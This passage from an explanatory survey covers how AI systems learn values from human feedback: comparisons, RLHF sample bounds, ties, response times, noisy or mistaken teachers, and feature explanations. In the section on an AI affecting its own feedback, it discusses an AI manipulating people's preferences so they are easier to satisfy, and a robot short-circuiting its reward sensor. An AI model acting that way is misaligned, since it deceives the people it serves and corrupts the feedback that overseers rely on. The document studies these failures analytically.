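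If k is finite, the learner can label a pool of n cases with a number of questions proportional to k log k log n. The proof starts with 4k + 1 cases drawn at random. As long as at least k of them remain, one must follow from the others and can be set aside. Repeating this step shows that at least 3k + 1 of the cases follow from the rest. The last case drawn is equally likely to be any of the 4k + 1, so it has at least a 3/4 chance of being one of these. A learner that has asked every question about 4k random cases can therefore expect to know the labels of at least three-quarters of the pool. It repeats this with the cases still unlabeled, and labels the whole pool in about 2 log n rounds. If k is infinite, the number of questions needed for error ε can again be proportional to 1/ε.

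Linear rules with three or more features have an infinite inference dimension. Kane and colleagues build n cases and n + 1 rules. One rule accepts every case, and each of the others rejects a different one. The cases have the same order of distance from the boundary under every rule. The learner can therefore predict the answer to every comparison, and it learns only from labels, one case at a time.

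The saving returns under either of two assumptions:

- **Short descriptions.** If each of d features is a whole number from 0 to N, the inference dimension is at most 16d log(4Nd). With d yes/no features, labels and comparisons together can settle all 2^d possible cases in a number of questions that grows roughly as d² log d. Labels alone would take exponentially many.
- **No hairline cases.** Let η be the smallest distance from the boundary in the pool divided by the largest. The number of questions then grows roughly as d log(1/η) log n. A pool whose closest case is a thousand times closer adds only about 10 to log(1/η). A wide margin can't make up for a large number of features, however. With n + 1 features, some pools of n cases need a number of questions proportional to n even when the margin is wide.

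General weighted rules still take many questions to learn, even with comparisons. There are so many such rules that any method that asks yes/no questions must ask on the order of d², which is 10,000 for 100 yes/no conditions. Kane and colleagues also leave open whether a learner could process the answers for all 2^d cases in a feasible amount of time.

A learner that could ask any yes/no question about the rule would halve the candidates every time, but people can't answer arbitrary questions. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) studies the trade-off between how many questions a learner asks and how complicated they are, and treats comparisons as simple questions. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues showed in *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) that when the rule is a line on a plane, a learner can get the same saving while storing only a fixed number of cases.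 Their learner labels only the cases it can infer with certainty and answers "I don't know" for the small share that remain. For an AI learning values, "I don't know" is better than a confident mistake because the AI can pass the unclear cases to a person.

### Comparisons in RLHF

RLHF also uses comparisons, but they are noisy and usually come without labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the better of two answers with probability σ(r), where r is the difference between their rewards.

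A comparison gives the learner a full bit only if the learner considered both replies equally likely and the person never errs. If r is 1, the person picks the better answer 73% of the time, and a learner with no idea which is better gains only about 0.16 bits. Finding three conditions among 100 requires 17.3 bits, so it would take at least about 100 comparisons if every one were this noisy.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how fast a reward model improves with more comparisons. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and fit the weights that make the observed choices most likely. With n comparisons, and apart from a correction for features that the data doesn't cover, the error in the weights is at most:

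C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here δ is the allowed chance of failure, C is an unspecified constant, and the error is measured on the kinds of differences that appear in the data. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The quantity γ equals 1/(2 + e^M + e^−M), where M is the largest possible reward. Raising M from 1 to 5 shrinks γ enough to multiply the number of comparisons in the bound by about 875. This is because the strength of a preference is inferred from how often people err, and they rarely err when one answer is far better.

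A reward model that is accurate on the data may still lead to bad behavior. Zhu and colleagues describe a problem with only four possible actions in which the AI picks the action with the highest estimated reward. On average it falls at least 0.1 short of the best action's reward, however many comparisons it has. This happens because the estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data can be too high by chance, and the AI picks the highest estimate. Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism, which scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), as long as the comparisons cover the features of the best answers, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They see this result as a theoretical reason for the common practice of penalizing a language model for moving far from its original behavior during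 RLHF.

Ranking several answers at once gives more information per reply than comparing two. There are 24 ways to rank four answers, so a ranking carries up to 4.6 bits, and the minimum for the three-condition example falls from 18 replies to 4. Ranking seven answers, about as many as people can compare reliably, lowers the minimum to 2. Some developers split each ranking into separate pairs before training. Zhu and colleagues prove that this works, and also that fitting the whole ranking makes better use of a large dataset.

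Later work relaxes the assumption that a reply depends only on the answers shown. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2025) let the reply also depend on a hidden state, such as a reader's growing frustration, and still prove that the number of interactions needed to come within ε of the best policy grows in proportion to 1/ε². They also study how to adapt methods designed for ratings to comparisons. A deployed system that asks users to compare two answers should make both good. They show that simply wrapping comparisons around a ratings method does not achieve this, because the average shortfall never shrinks to zero, and they build a conversion that does.

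### Choosing well without learning every value

A learner that only has to pick a good answer may not need an accurate reward model. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, written in August 2026, Steve Hanneke, Hongao Wang and Mingyue Xu study an AI that generates several answers to a prompt and has to select a good one. Each answer is either good or bad, and for each training prompt, a person marks every answer in a batch.

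The alignment dimension of a class of reward functions is the largest number of answer pairs for which, whichever answer is chosen as the winner in each pair, some reward function in the class approves all the winners and rejects all the losers. A class is learnable in this setting exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

In the running example, one pair could be a booking that fails only condition 1 and one that fails only condition 2. The next pair would use conditions 3 and 4, and so on, for 50 pairs. Whichever booking wins in each pair, the rule that requires exactly the conditions the losers fail accepts every winner and rejects every loser. The alignment dimension is therefore at least 50. It can't exceed the VC dimension, which is 100.

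The two dimensions can differ by much more. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers, a plain one that is always good and an elaborate one that may be good or bad. With infinitely many prompts, the VC dimension is infinite, because the elaborate answers can be good or bad in any combination. But the alignment dimension is 0, because no reward function prefers the elaborate answer to the plain one. An AI can select correctly without any training, as long as at least one answer in the batch it generates is good. It picks the plain answer if the batch contains one. If the batch contains only the elaborate answer, that answer must be good. An AI that first fitted a reward function to its data could do worse, because it might wrongly approve the elaborate answer to a new prompt and choose it.

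For other classes, the learner trains a program to compare a good answer with a bad one, then holds a tournament among all the answers in the batch. If the program judges every good–bad pair correctly, each good answer beats all the bad ones, so a good answer wins if the batch is large enough to contain one. If one answer in eight is good and the AI may fail on 1% of prompts, the theorem requires a batch of 43 answers, and a person has to mark all 43 for each training prompt. These marks are labels, and the learner derives the comparisons from them. Hanneke and colleagues leave open what happens when rewards come in degrees and people give only preferences.

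### Ties and a third option

When both outcomes are acceptable, someone who cares only about acceptability has no reason to prefer either, so if they have to choose, their choice is random. In the example with 100 conditions, the AI can compare each test outcome with one that meets all 100 conditions, which is certainly acceptable. If the person may answer "no difference", that answer shows the test outcome is acceptable too. Each comparison then gives the same information as one membership query, so the AI needs at most 25 comparisons.

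If the person has to pick one of the two outcomes, an unacceptable test outcome always loses, but an acceptable one also loses half the time. The AI therefore has to repeat each comparison up to nine times to keep the total risk of error below 5%, so it may need 225 comparisons. The person's random choices must also be independent, which they won't be if the person remembers the previous answer. Allowing the third option saves up to nine-tenths of the replies. By the counting argument, it also lowers the minimum from 18 replies to 11.

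Ties are common in practice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models. Among closely matched pairs of models, the median share of ties was 21.1%. Across all pairs with enough votes, ties became rarer as the gap between the models grew, with a correlation of −0.575. If 21.1% of replies are ties and the rest are evenly split, each reply can carry up to about 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forced choice. Analysts who discard ties lose evidence that two models are close and overestimate how easily they can tell the models apart.

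A third option, to abstain, also helps to interpret disagreement between people. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and the votes split 50 to 50. Perhaps half of them firmly prefer each answer, or perhaps nobody cares and everyone picked at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish situations like these, no matter how many votes there are or how good the statistical method is. If people could abstain, nobody would in the first situation and everybody might in the second. An abstention is still ambiguous, since a person may find the answers equal, find them impossible to compare, or just want to move on.

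### Strength of preference and response time

People can also state how strong a preference is. In deck-of-cards methods, a person ranks some options and places blank cards between them to show the size of each gap. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) simulates users who can't choose between some of the options. When about 37% of sessions contained a tie, one score for the quality of the inferred ranking fell from 0.418 to 0.335. Each tie removes one gap from the data, so it is less informative than a stated gap, though more informative than a forced guess.

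Stating strengths takes effort, whereas a computer can record response times for free. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a limit on either side. If the options differ in reward by r, and the limits are 1 and −1, the model predicts:

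- The person picks the better option with probability σ(2r), which is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale.
- The average decision time is tanh(r)/r, or 1 if the options are equally good.

If choosing the better option counts as 1 and choosing the other counts as −1, the average choice is tanh(r). Dividing this average by the average time gives r. The table uses the formulas of Sawarni and colleagues to estimate how many comparisons of one pair a learner would need to measure r with a standard error of 0.5.

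| Reward difference, r | Picks the better option | Average decision time | Comparisons needed, choices only | Comparisons needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 405 | 12 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 22,000 | 20 |

When a learner sees only a person's choices, it can judge how strong a preference is only from how often the person picks the option they like less, which rarely happens when the preference is strong. If it also sees response times, it can use a quick decision as a sign of a strong preference. The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with r when the learner uses choices alone, but only in proportion to r when it also uses response times.

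The experiments support the method less strongly than the formulas do. Sawarni and colleagues tested it on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images and found clearly smaller errors, but they used an existing reward model in place of people and simulated both the choices and the decision times. The method's model of how people decide also separates the time spent deciding from the time spent taking in the options. That is easier with two pictures than with two long answers, where a slow reply may only mean there was a lot to read.

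### Does the exponential saving carry over to RLHF?

The theorem of Kane and colleagues doesn't apply to RLHF as developers usually practise it. It requires that the learner chooses its own questions, that the comparisons are truthful, and that the learner gets labels as well as comparisons. RLHF usually lacks these labels, which are essential. In the clock example, seven comparisons found the least-liked departure time, but only a label could show whether the traveller would accept it.

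The theorem also allows comparisons between any two cases in the pool, whereas people in RLHF usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues note that their mathematics also works for comparing answers to different prompts. But a person may find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice.

Noise is a more serious obstacle. Kane and colleagues name Bradley–Terry errors as a problem for future work. A binary search moves towards cases that are nearly equal, which are the ones people get wrong most often under Bradley–Terry. If two rewards differ by 1, a majority of 11 independent answers is right about 95% of the time, but if they differ by 0.1, the same accuracy takes about 1,080 answers. The saving could survive if every pair the learner had to compare differed by at least some fixed amount, because repetition would then multiply the number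 of questions by a constant. It would not survive if the aim were to measure rewards ever more precisely. Each answer gives only limited information about the size of a difference, even when the pair is perfectly chosen, so halving the error still takes about four times as many answers. Repetition also can't correct a bias that all the answers share.

Finally, the person's preferences have to follow the same score that decides acceptability. In the running example, a traveller may require three conditions but, among acceptable trips, prefer one with a window seat. An AI that took this preference as a sign of distance from the boundary could conclude that acceptability depends partly on having a window seat, and so reject good trips without one.

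## Teachers who are wrong, inconsistent or unable to answer, from 2016

Most theorems about learning from questions, chosen examples and demonstrations assume a teacher who always answers correctly. Real people sometimes misread questions, contradict themselves or cannot answer. A learner can cope with random mistakes if it gets moderately more feedback, but mistakes that follow a pattern can make learning impossible.

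### Random mistakes and blind spots

In the example with 100 candidate conditions, an AI can find the three required ones by asking at most 25 yes/no questions about outcomes it has designed. Suppose each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. All 25 answers will be right only about 7% of the time. If the AI asks each question nine times and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.09% per question. The search then takes at most 225 answers and fails at most about 2.2% of the time.

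The AI needs fewer answers if it repeats each question only until yes or no leads by four. This takes about five answers per question, or 125 for the whole search, and lowers the risk of failure to 0.4%. If 40% of answers are wrong, the AI needs a lead of 18 to keep the risk below 2%, and the search takes about 2,250 answers.

Now suppose the teacher makes no random mistakes but always overlooks one of the three conditions. The AI finds the other two, asks about an outcome that meets only those, and stops when the teacher accepts it. This takes at most 17 questions. All the answers fit a rule in the hypothesis class, so the AI has no sign that anything is wrong, and repeating the questions would lead to the same rule. If each condition holds in half of all bookings, independently of the others, then half of the bookings the AI accepts will be unacceptable.

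### Choosing which teacher to ask

Asking several people helps if they make different mistakes, but the AI then has to decide whose answers to rely on. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that almost all deployed RLHF systems treat feedback as if it came from a single person. In the projects it cites, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

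The hidden utility bandit is a model in which, at each step, the AI either takes an action, whose reward it can't see, or pays a teacher to compare two items. All the teachers have the same values, but they differ in cost and in accuracy, β. A teacher picks the better of two items with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in value. A teacher with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very high β is almost always right.

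The most accurate teacher isn't always the most useful. In one example, an AI recommends conferences to a student. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers. If application papers are worth 8 points to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, the first conference is better, by 6.6 points to 5.6. If application papers are worth only 6, the second is better, by 5.2 to 5.0. The AI therefore needs to know whether application papers are worth 3 points more than benchmark papers or 1 point more. The table shows how many comparisons it would need to tell these cases apart with a 5% risk of error. The example has three teachers, with β at 0, 0.01 and 50, and the table adds a fourth with β at 0.5.

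| Teacher's β | Picks the application paper if the gap is 3 | Picks it if the gap is 1 | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 0.01 | 50.75% | 50.25% | About 108,000 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | About 54 |
| 50 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | No realistic number |

Freedman and colleagues tested a planner that decides when to ask and whom to ask. Over 20 simulated recommendation tasks of 1,000 steps each, it earned more reward than methods that collect feedback for a fixed period and then stop. When the planner could choose only when to ask, and the teacher was picked at random, it usually failed to identify the best conference. But the fixed-period methods were weak baselines because they relied entirely on the teacher with β = 0.01, whose answers are close to random.

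The paper's limits on the number of questions need correcting. With r correct answers required, a worst-case accuracy of p and a confidence setting κ, the upper limit is:

t ≤ r(1 − p) / (pκ)

With r = 10, p = 0.99 and κ = 0.05, the formula allows only two questions, although the learner needs ten correct answers. The formula looks like a limit on wrong answers, so the learner should add r to it, which gives about 12 questions here. The lower limit grows with the number of pairs of items, N(N − 1)/2. It assumes that the learner asks about each pair until it gets a correct answer, but a learner cannot know which answer is correct.

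In the running example, a more accurate teacher can be worth a higher price. An expert who is right 99% of the time needs only three votes per question, or 75 answers in all, and the search fails at most 0.75% of the time. With majority votes, the expert is cheaper overall if each answer costs less than three times as much as one from the teacher who is right 90% of the time. But β measures only random error, and choosing a different teacher doesn't help if every available teacher overlooks the same condition.

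### Can behavior separate values from irrationality?

An AI could try to correct for people's systematic mistakes by learning their biases and values together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone doesn't contain enough information for this. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's habits and biases. If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits any behavior.

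For example, all of these fit someone who walks around a flower bed:

| How the person plans | What the person values |
|---|---|
| Plans well | Dislikes walking in flower beds |
| Acts the same way whatever the rewards are | Nothing |
| Takes the step with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for each step they would in fact take, 0 for any other |
| Takes the step with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for each step they would in fact take, 0 for any other |
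| Plans perfectly to get as little reward as possible | Loves walking in flower beds |

An AI that believed the last explanation would take the person straight through the flowers. Watching someone in new situations can resolve some of the ambiguity that remains with an optimal demonstrator, but it doesn't help here because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

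Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same evidence by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function also gives the person's behavior, after one short addition that runs the planner on the reward function. The shortest description of the behavior is therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of it.
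2. Another short addition turns a description of the behavior into an empty explanation, such as "acts this way whatever the rewards are". The empty explanations are therefore among the simplest.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function reverses the person's values and leaves the behavior unchanged. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

The argument assumes a programming language in which these additions are short. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still doesn't favor the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the empty ones, mainly because it would have to describe each bias in numbers. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect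 seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, 20 extra bits would make the sensible explanation about a million times less likely than an empty one.

One reply is to give the AI assumptions about how people reason. People regularly judge each other's motives and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions, which the two researchers call normative. In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman presented a method for inferring preferences together with particular biases, such as overvaluing the near future. The method depends on having the right list of biases. A 2019 proposal starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adapts it to fit the behavior of someone who makes systematic errors.

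Even a weak assumption can rule out reversed values. In the running example, the assumption is that an outcome meeting all 100 conditions must be acceptable. If the teacher rejects such an outcome, something is wrong with the teacher's answers. If the only possible fault is that the teacher reverses every answer, the AI can reverse them back. This check wouldn't detect a teacher who overlooks one condition, because that teacher would also accept the outcome.

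Another reply is to look for evidence about how the person reaches decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a strong hand and calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, its code would show whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. For a human Alice, someone would first have to work out which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, itself a hard problem.

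Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the theorem, because answers and explanations are also behavior, and explanations can be faulty. Richer feedback helps only if the AI makes a reasonable assumption about how people produce it. For example, a learner can find the three conditions with 225 noisy answers because it assumes each answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

### When the AI affects its own feedback

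An AI can also cause the errors in its feedback. A system that shows people manipulative adverts may conclude from their purchases that they love the products. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can have a reason to do this even if it thinks the resulting preferences are probably not genuine. Suppose serving someone's original preferences is worth 10. The AI could instead give the person new preferences that are very easy to satisfy. Doing so is worth 2,000 if the new preferences are genuine, but only 5 if the original ones are. If the AI gives the new preferences a 1% chance of being genuine, it expects about 25 from the manipulation (0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 5), which is more than 10.

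Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a more general problem, in which the reward an AI observes may differ from the true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

If the corruption can take any form, the robot can't learn what to do. For every set of true rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror-image set that replaces each reward r with 1 − r, and a different pattern of corruption can make the sensor readings identical. The robot therefore behaves the same way in both cases, and its true rewards in the two cases add up to 1 at every step, so it can't do well in both. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, every strategy loses at least half as much as the worst possible strategy.

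An AI can perform badly even when few states give false reward readings. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which high rewards are common, the AI can't get trapped, and at most two states give false readings. If ten states might be corrupt, the AI can still lose 0.9 of a possible 1 point per step, even if it treats readings only as evidence about the true reward. This is because the states that look best and worst may really be the other way round.

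The difficulty comes from learning about each state only while in it. Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen or the shower, each room is worth either 0 or 1, and at most one room gives false readings. In the kitchen, the robot reads a reward of 0 for being there, and in the shower it reads 1. Three explanations fit:

- Both readings are true, so only the shower is good.
- The shower's reading is false, so neither room is good.
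- The kitchen's reading is false, so both rooms are good.

Now suppose that in each room the robot gets readings for both rooms, and they all show 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. Any explanation other than the first would require false readings in both rooms, so the robot can be sure that only the shower is good. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. An AI can get it from stories, from watching people choose between situations, or from careful human evaluations of situations it isn't in.

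They prove that the AI can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt places. If two places may be corrupt, five are enough, because at least three of them must be right. The time limit in their proof is finite but can be very long. With ten states and ten actions, it is 400,000 steps even if every state can be reached in one step.

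This works when errors depend on where the AI is, as with a faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues say that other assumptions probably suit irrational people better. Someone who overlooks late arrivals will do so wherever the AI is when it asks. But different people can provide independent viewpoints. If no two of three teachers overlook the same condition, the AI can ask all three and take the majority answer. In the running example, it would find the right rule with at most 75 answers. Taking the majority fails if two of the teachers overlook the same condition.

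If the AI can't get other viewpoints, it can limit the damage from false scores by choosing at random among many high-scoring options instead of picking the highest-scoring one. If 100 options score highly enough and at most two of them have false scores, it picks an option with a false score at most 2% of the time.

### Knowing where the feedback is unreliable

People may judge poorly in only a small share of cases, such as unusual medical decisions. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies how much it helps to tell the learner which cases these are. According to the abstract, a learner without this information needs exponentially many samples, but the theorems don't support this claim.

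In Gaikwad's model, two reward functions differ only on a share α of cases. On these cases, people pick the truly better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. On all other cases, their answers are coin flips. Let γ be the average loss from acting on the wrong reward function. After n randomly drawn cases, the learner's worst-case expected loss is at least:

(γ/4) e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε)

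For small ε, κ is about 8ε². If a "calibration oracle" marks the cases where the reward functions differ, the learner can reduce its expected loss to η after drawing an average of at most this many cases:

Q = ln(γ/η) / (2αε²)

Suppose the reward functions differ on 1% of cases, answers split 60 to 40, and the learner must reduce its expected loss to 1% of γ. Without the oracle, it needs at least about 4,000 cases. With the oracle, about 23,000 are enough. Both figures grow in proportion to 1/(αε²), not exponentially, so they don't show that the oracle makes any difference. The exponential in the first formula describes how quickly the minimum possible loss shrinks as the learner sees more cases.

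The oracle is also unnecessary in the proof, because the learner there has to choose between two known reward functions and can compare them to see where they differ. A real learner wouldn't have this knowledge, so the oracle could save a lot of human effort. In the example, it would mark only about 230 of the 23,000 cases, and people would need to judge only those.

A more serious problem is that the feedback in the proof doesn't match its description. Suppose hotel A is better in one world and hotel B is better in the other. In the first world, people pick the better hotel 60% of the time, so 60% of the answers favor A. In the second, they pick the better hotel only 40% of the time, so again 60% of the answers favor A. The learner gets the same feedback in both worlds, so it can't tell them apart, even with the oracle. This is the reversed-values problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.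 The proof instead assumes that the answers lean towards A in one world and B in the other, which makes the worlds easy to tell apart with enough answers.

Gaikwad also considers an oracle that misses some of the relevant cases. One step of the proof for this oracle is wrong when it raises no false alarms, because every marked case is then relevant. The conclusion still holds for the number of cases drawn, which doubles if the oracle finds only half of the relevant cases. Gaikwad outlines simulations but reports no results from them.

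### Questions that go unanswered or do harm

A person may also be unable to answer a question, or asking it may do harm, for instance by manipulating them. Vaccine researchers may similarly get no answer when an infection causes no symptoms. Freedman and colleagues model the researchers' tests as teachers that differ in cost and accuracy.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed dialogic reinforcement learning, in which an AI asks its user questions in an expressive formal language. A simplified version of the problem works as follows:

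- Each possible world gives every action a reward between 0 and 1. It also classes every combination of a question and an annotation as "good", "bad" or "ugly". The annotation is information for the user that comes with the question.
- Each hypothesis is a set of beliefs the user might have, in the form of probabilities for the possible worlds. The AI has a prior over the hypotheses but doesn't know which one is right.
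- In each round, the AI either asks a question or takes an action. An action earns its reward and ends the game.
- The answer to a good question is a number, the user's expected value for whatever the AI asked about. A bad question gets no answer. An ugly one ends the game with a reward of zero.

The AI aims to ask few questions and still do nearly as well, by the user's own beliefs, as it would if it knew those beliefs from the start. If it expects a reward of 0.6 from acting now and 0.9 from acting after it gets an answer, asking is worthwhile only if the chance that the question is ugly is below one in three. Questions can concern any feature of the world, including whether another question would do harm, so the AI may also be able to ask about the risk first. This helps only if that first question is itself safe.

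Kosoy posed this as a research problem and did not prove any bounds. Kosoy suggested looking first for bounds that depend on the number of actions, questions and hypotheses, and then for a measure similar to the VC dimension. Some simple cases are easy to work out. If every question is good but each can rule out only one of N hypotheses, the AI may need N − 1 questions, as in the password example. If the AI has no question that it knows to be safe enough, it has to act on its prior.

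In the running example, unanswerable questions are a smaller problem than ugly ones. If half of the questions about artificial outcomes get no answer, but the AI can always find an equivalent question, the search takes about 50 attempts instead of 25. But if each of 25 questions has an independent 1% chance of being ugly, the search fails about 22% of the time.

Users also change their minds. Kosoy suggests treating the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with their own beliefs and reward function. This lets the AI distinguish a user who learns more about what they value from one whose values have changed, and gives it a reason to encourage learning and avoid changes in values.

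This approach still assumes that one of the AI's hypotheses describes the user's beliefs accurately. Kosoy therefore proposes a separate safety requirement for cases where none does, based on a comparison of two AIs. One learns and acts freely until some event, while the other follows a fairly safe default policy until the same event. From then on, both do whatever is best according to the user's beliefs. The free AI meets the requirement if it does at least about as well as the cautious one, whatever the event is. An AI that had permanently destroyed good options would fail, even if it had done no harm by the time of the event.

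Kosoy argues, but has not proved, that an AI could meet this requirement by testing how well it predicts the user's answers and taking only actions that those predictions show to be safe. One difficulty is that the AI may predict an answer correctly without knowing whether the user would still give it after hearing a good counterargument.

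## Explanations that name the relevant feature, from 2018

People often give reasons for their judgments without being asked, but labels and comparisons don't include those reasons. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) imagine someone who tells an electronic assistant that they liked a film and then adds, "I really like John Hurt." The remark takes almost no effort, and it can help the assistant choose the next film more than knowing that the person liked this one. The paper formalizes such remarks as feedback in which a teacher corrects a mistake by naming one feature that separates two cases.

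In each round, the learner meets a new case, predicts its label, and points to an earlier case with that label that it considers similar. If the prediction is right, the teacher says nothing. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that distinguishes the new case from the earlier one. For example, the learner might take a seahorse for a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water. The feature only has to separate animals like seahorses from animals like horses, so it doesn't matter that whales live in water too.

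The theory assumes that the cases fall into m groups, which the learner doesn't know. All the cases in a group have the same label, and a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. The learner keeps a list of rules, each attached to an earlier case, and uses the label of the first case it saw as a default:

1. If a new case fits a rule, the learner predicts that rule's label. If the teacher corrects it, the learner narrows the rule so that it no longer covers cases with the named feature.
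2. If the case fits no rule, the learner predicts the default label. If the teacher corrects it, the learner starts a new rule for this case, which at first requires only the named feature.

Dasgupta and colleagues ran this method on 101 animals with 21 yes/no features. At one point the learner had a rule, attached to a tortoise, that any non-aquatic animal is a reptile, so it called a ladybird a reptile. The correction was "six legs", and the rule became "not aquatic and not six-legged". The learner made 14 mistakes before its list was right, even though a program picked the separating features at random and a person might have picked more useful ones.

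### Why the number of features doesn't matter

Each mistake adds one feature to one rule, so the number of mistakes equals the total number of features across all the rules. The learner starts a rule only for a case that no existing rule covers, and each rule covers the whole group its first case came from, so there are at most m rules. Correcting a rule excludes the entire group of the misjudged case, so each of the other m − 1 groups can add a feature to the rule only once. A rule therefore has at most m features, including the one it started with, and the learner makes at most m² mistakes.

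The limit on mistakes does not depend on the number of possible features, which can even be infinite, because the learner uses only features that the teacher has named. The limit is also close to the best possible. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that every method makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to m² in the worst case.

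Explanations also save computing time on DNF formulas, which are hard to learn from labels alone. When explanations name the relevant feature, a fast variant of the method learns a formula made of m lists of k conditions after at most m(k + 1) mistakes, which is six for two lists of two conditions.

One referee for the NIPS (2018) conference objected, in a review published with the paper, that the method seems to shift the whole effort of building the model to the user. The objection has some force, because every feature in the finished list came from the teacher. But the teacher only has to say what is wrong with one case at a time, without writing out the rule in advance or even knowing it as a rule.

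### Three corrections for three conditions

In the example with 100 candidate conditions, the AI can start from one acceptable booking and approve everything. Each time it approves a bad booking, the traveller names one required condition that the booking fails, and the AI requires that condition from then on. After three corrections, it has the whole rule. It doesn't need to be told in advance that there are three conditions, and the bookings can be ordinary ones.

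Naming three different conditions out of 100 conveys about 19.9 bits, slightly more than the 17.3 needed. The extra bits come from the order in which the traveller names them, which the AI doesn't need. If each condition holds in half of all bookings, independently of the others, the AI hears all three after an average of about 12 random bookings, compared with about 88 for the striking-out method.

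This count leaves out two drawbacks. The traveller has to notice every wrong approval, and the AI learns only by making wrong approvals, which are the more dangerous kind of mistake. If a required condition fails in one booking in 10,000, the AI will probably approve thousands of bookings without learning of the condition, and then approve the harmful one. Starting from the safe side, with all 100 conditions required, takes many more corrections. If each explanation names only one unnecessary condition, the AI may still need 97, the same number as with unexplained counterexamples.

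In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people compare two mushrooms and also say which features mattered. They report that the richer questions did not significantly increase people's effort, and that in their tests the learner inferred accurate rewards from fewer comparisons.

Their method also uses what people leave out. Suppose someone prefers one flight to another because of its price and arrival time, and doesn't mention seven other features that differ. Peng and colleagues assume that the person would make the same choice if the flights exchanged any combination of these seven. That gives 127 extra training comparisons from one reply. Some of them will be wrong if the unmentioned features matter a little, because several small differences can together outweigh the price. Peng and colleagues also note that some preferences don't divide into features.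 For example, a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, color or size.

### When explanations are sometimes wrong

The 2018 method can handle a wrong explanation by treating it as correct and dividing the groups more finely, but this can greatly raise the limit on mistakes. Dasgupta and Sabato describe a case in which every outcome has the same label except one. To account for the exception, the learner has to replace a single group with at least d + 1 groups, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, the limit, which is m² mistakes for m groups, rises from 1 to at least 10,201, and the method loses the advantage of a limit that doesn't depend on the number of features.

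They therefore allow up to k exceptions. An exception may be an unusual case, such as a platypus among the mammals, or a case where the teacher names the wrong feature. Their learner changes a rule only after corrections have named the same feature too many times for all of them to be exceptions. It also deletes rules that collect too many features or too many stray corrections. If the exceptions may all involve the same feature, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to km(m + k), a bound that grows with the square of k.

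Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found a simpler method with a lower limit. The learner acts on every correction at once but deletes any rule that reaches m features. In this version rules start with no features, so a sound rule never has more than m − 1, one for each other group. A rule that reaches m must have come from an exception or picked up a wrong feature from one. The learner creates at most m + k rules and deletes at most k of them, so it makes at most this many mistakes:

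m(m − 1) + mk

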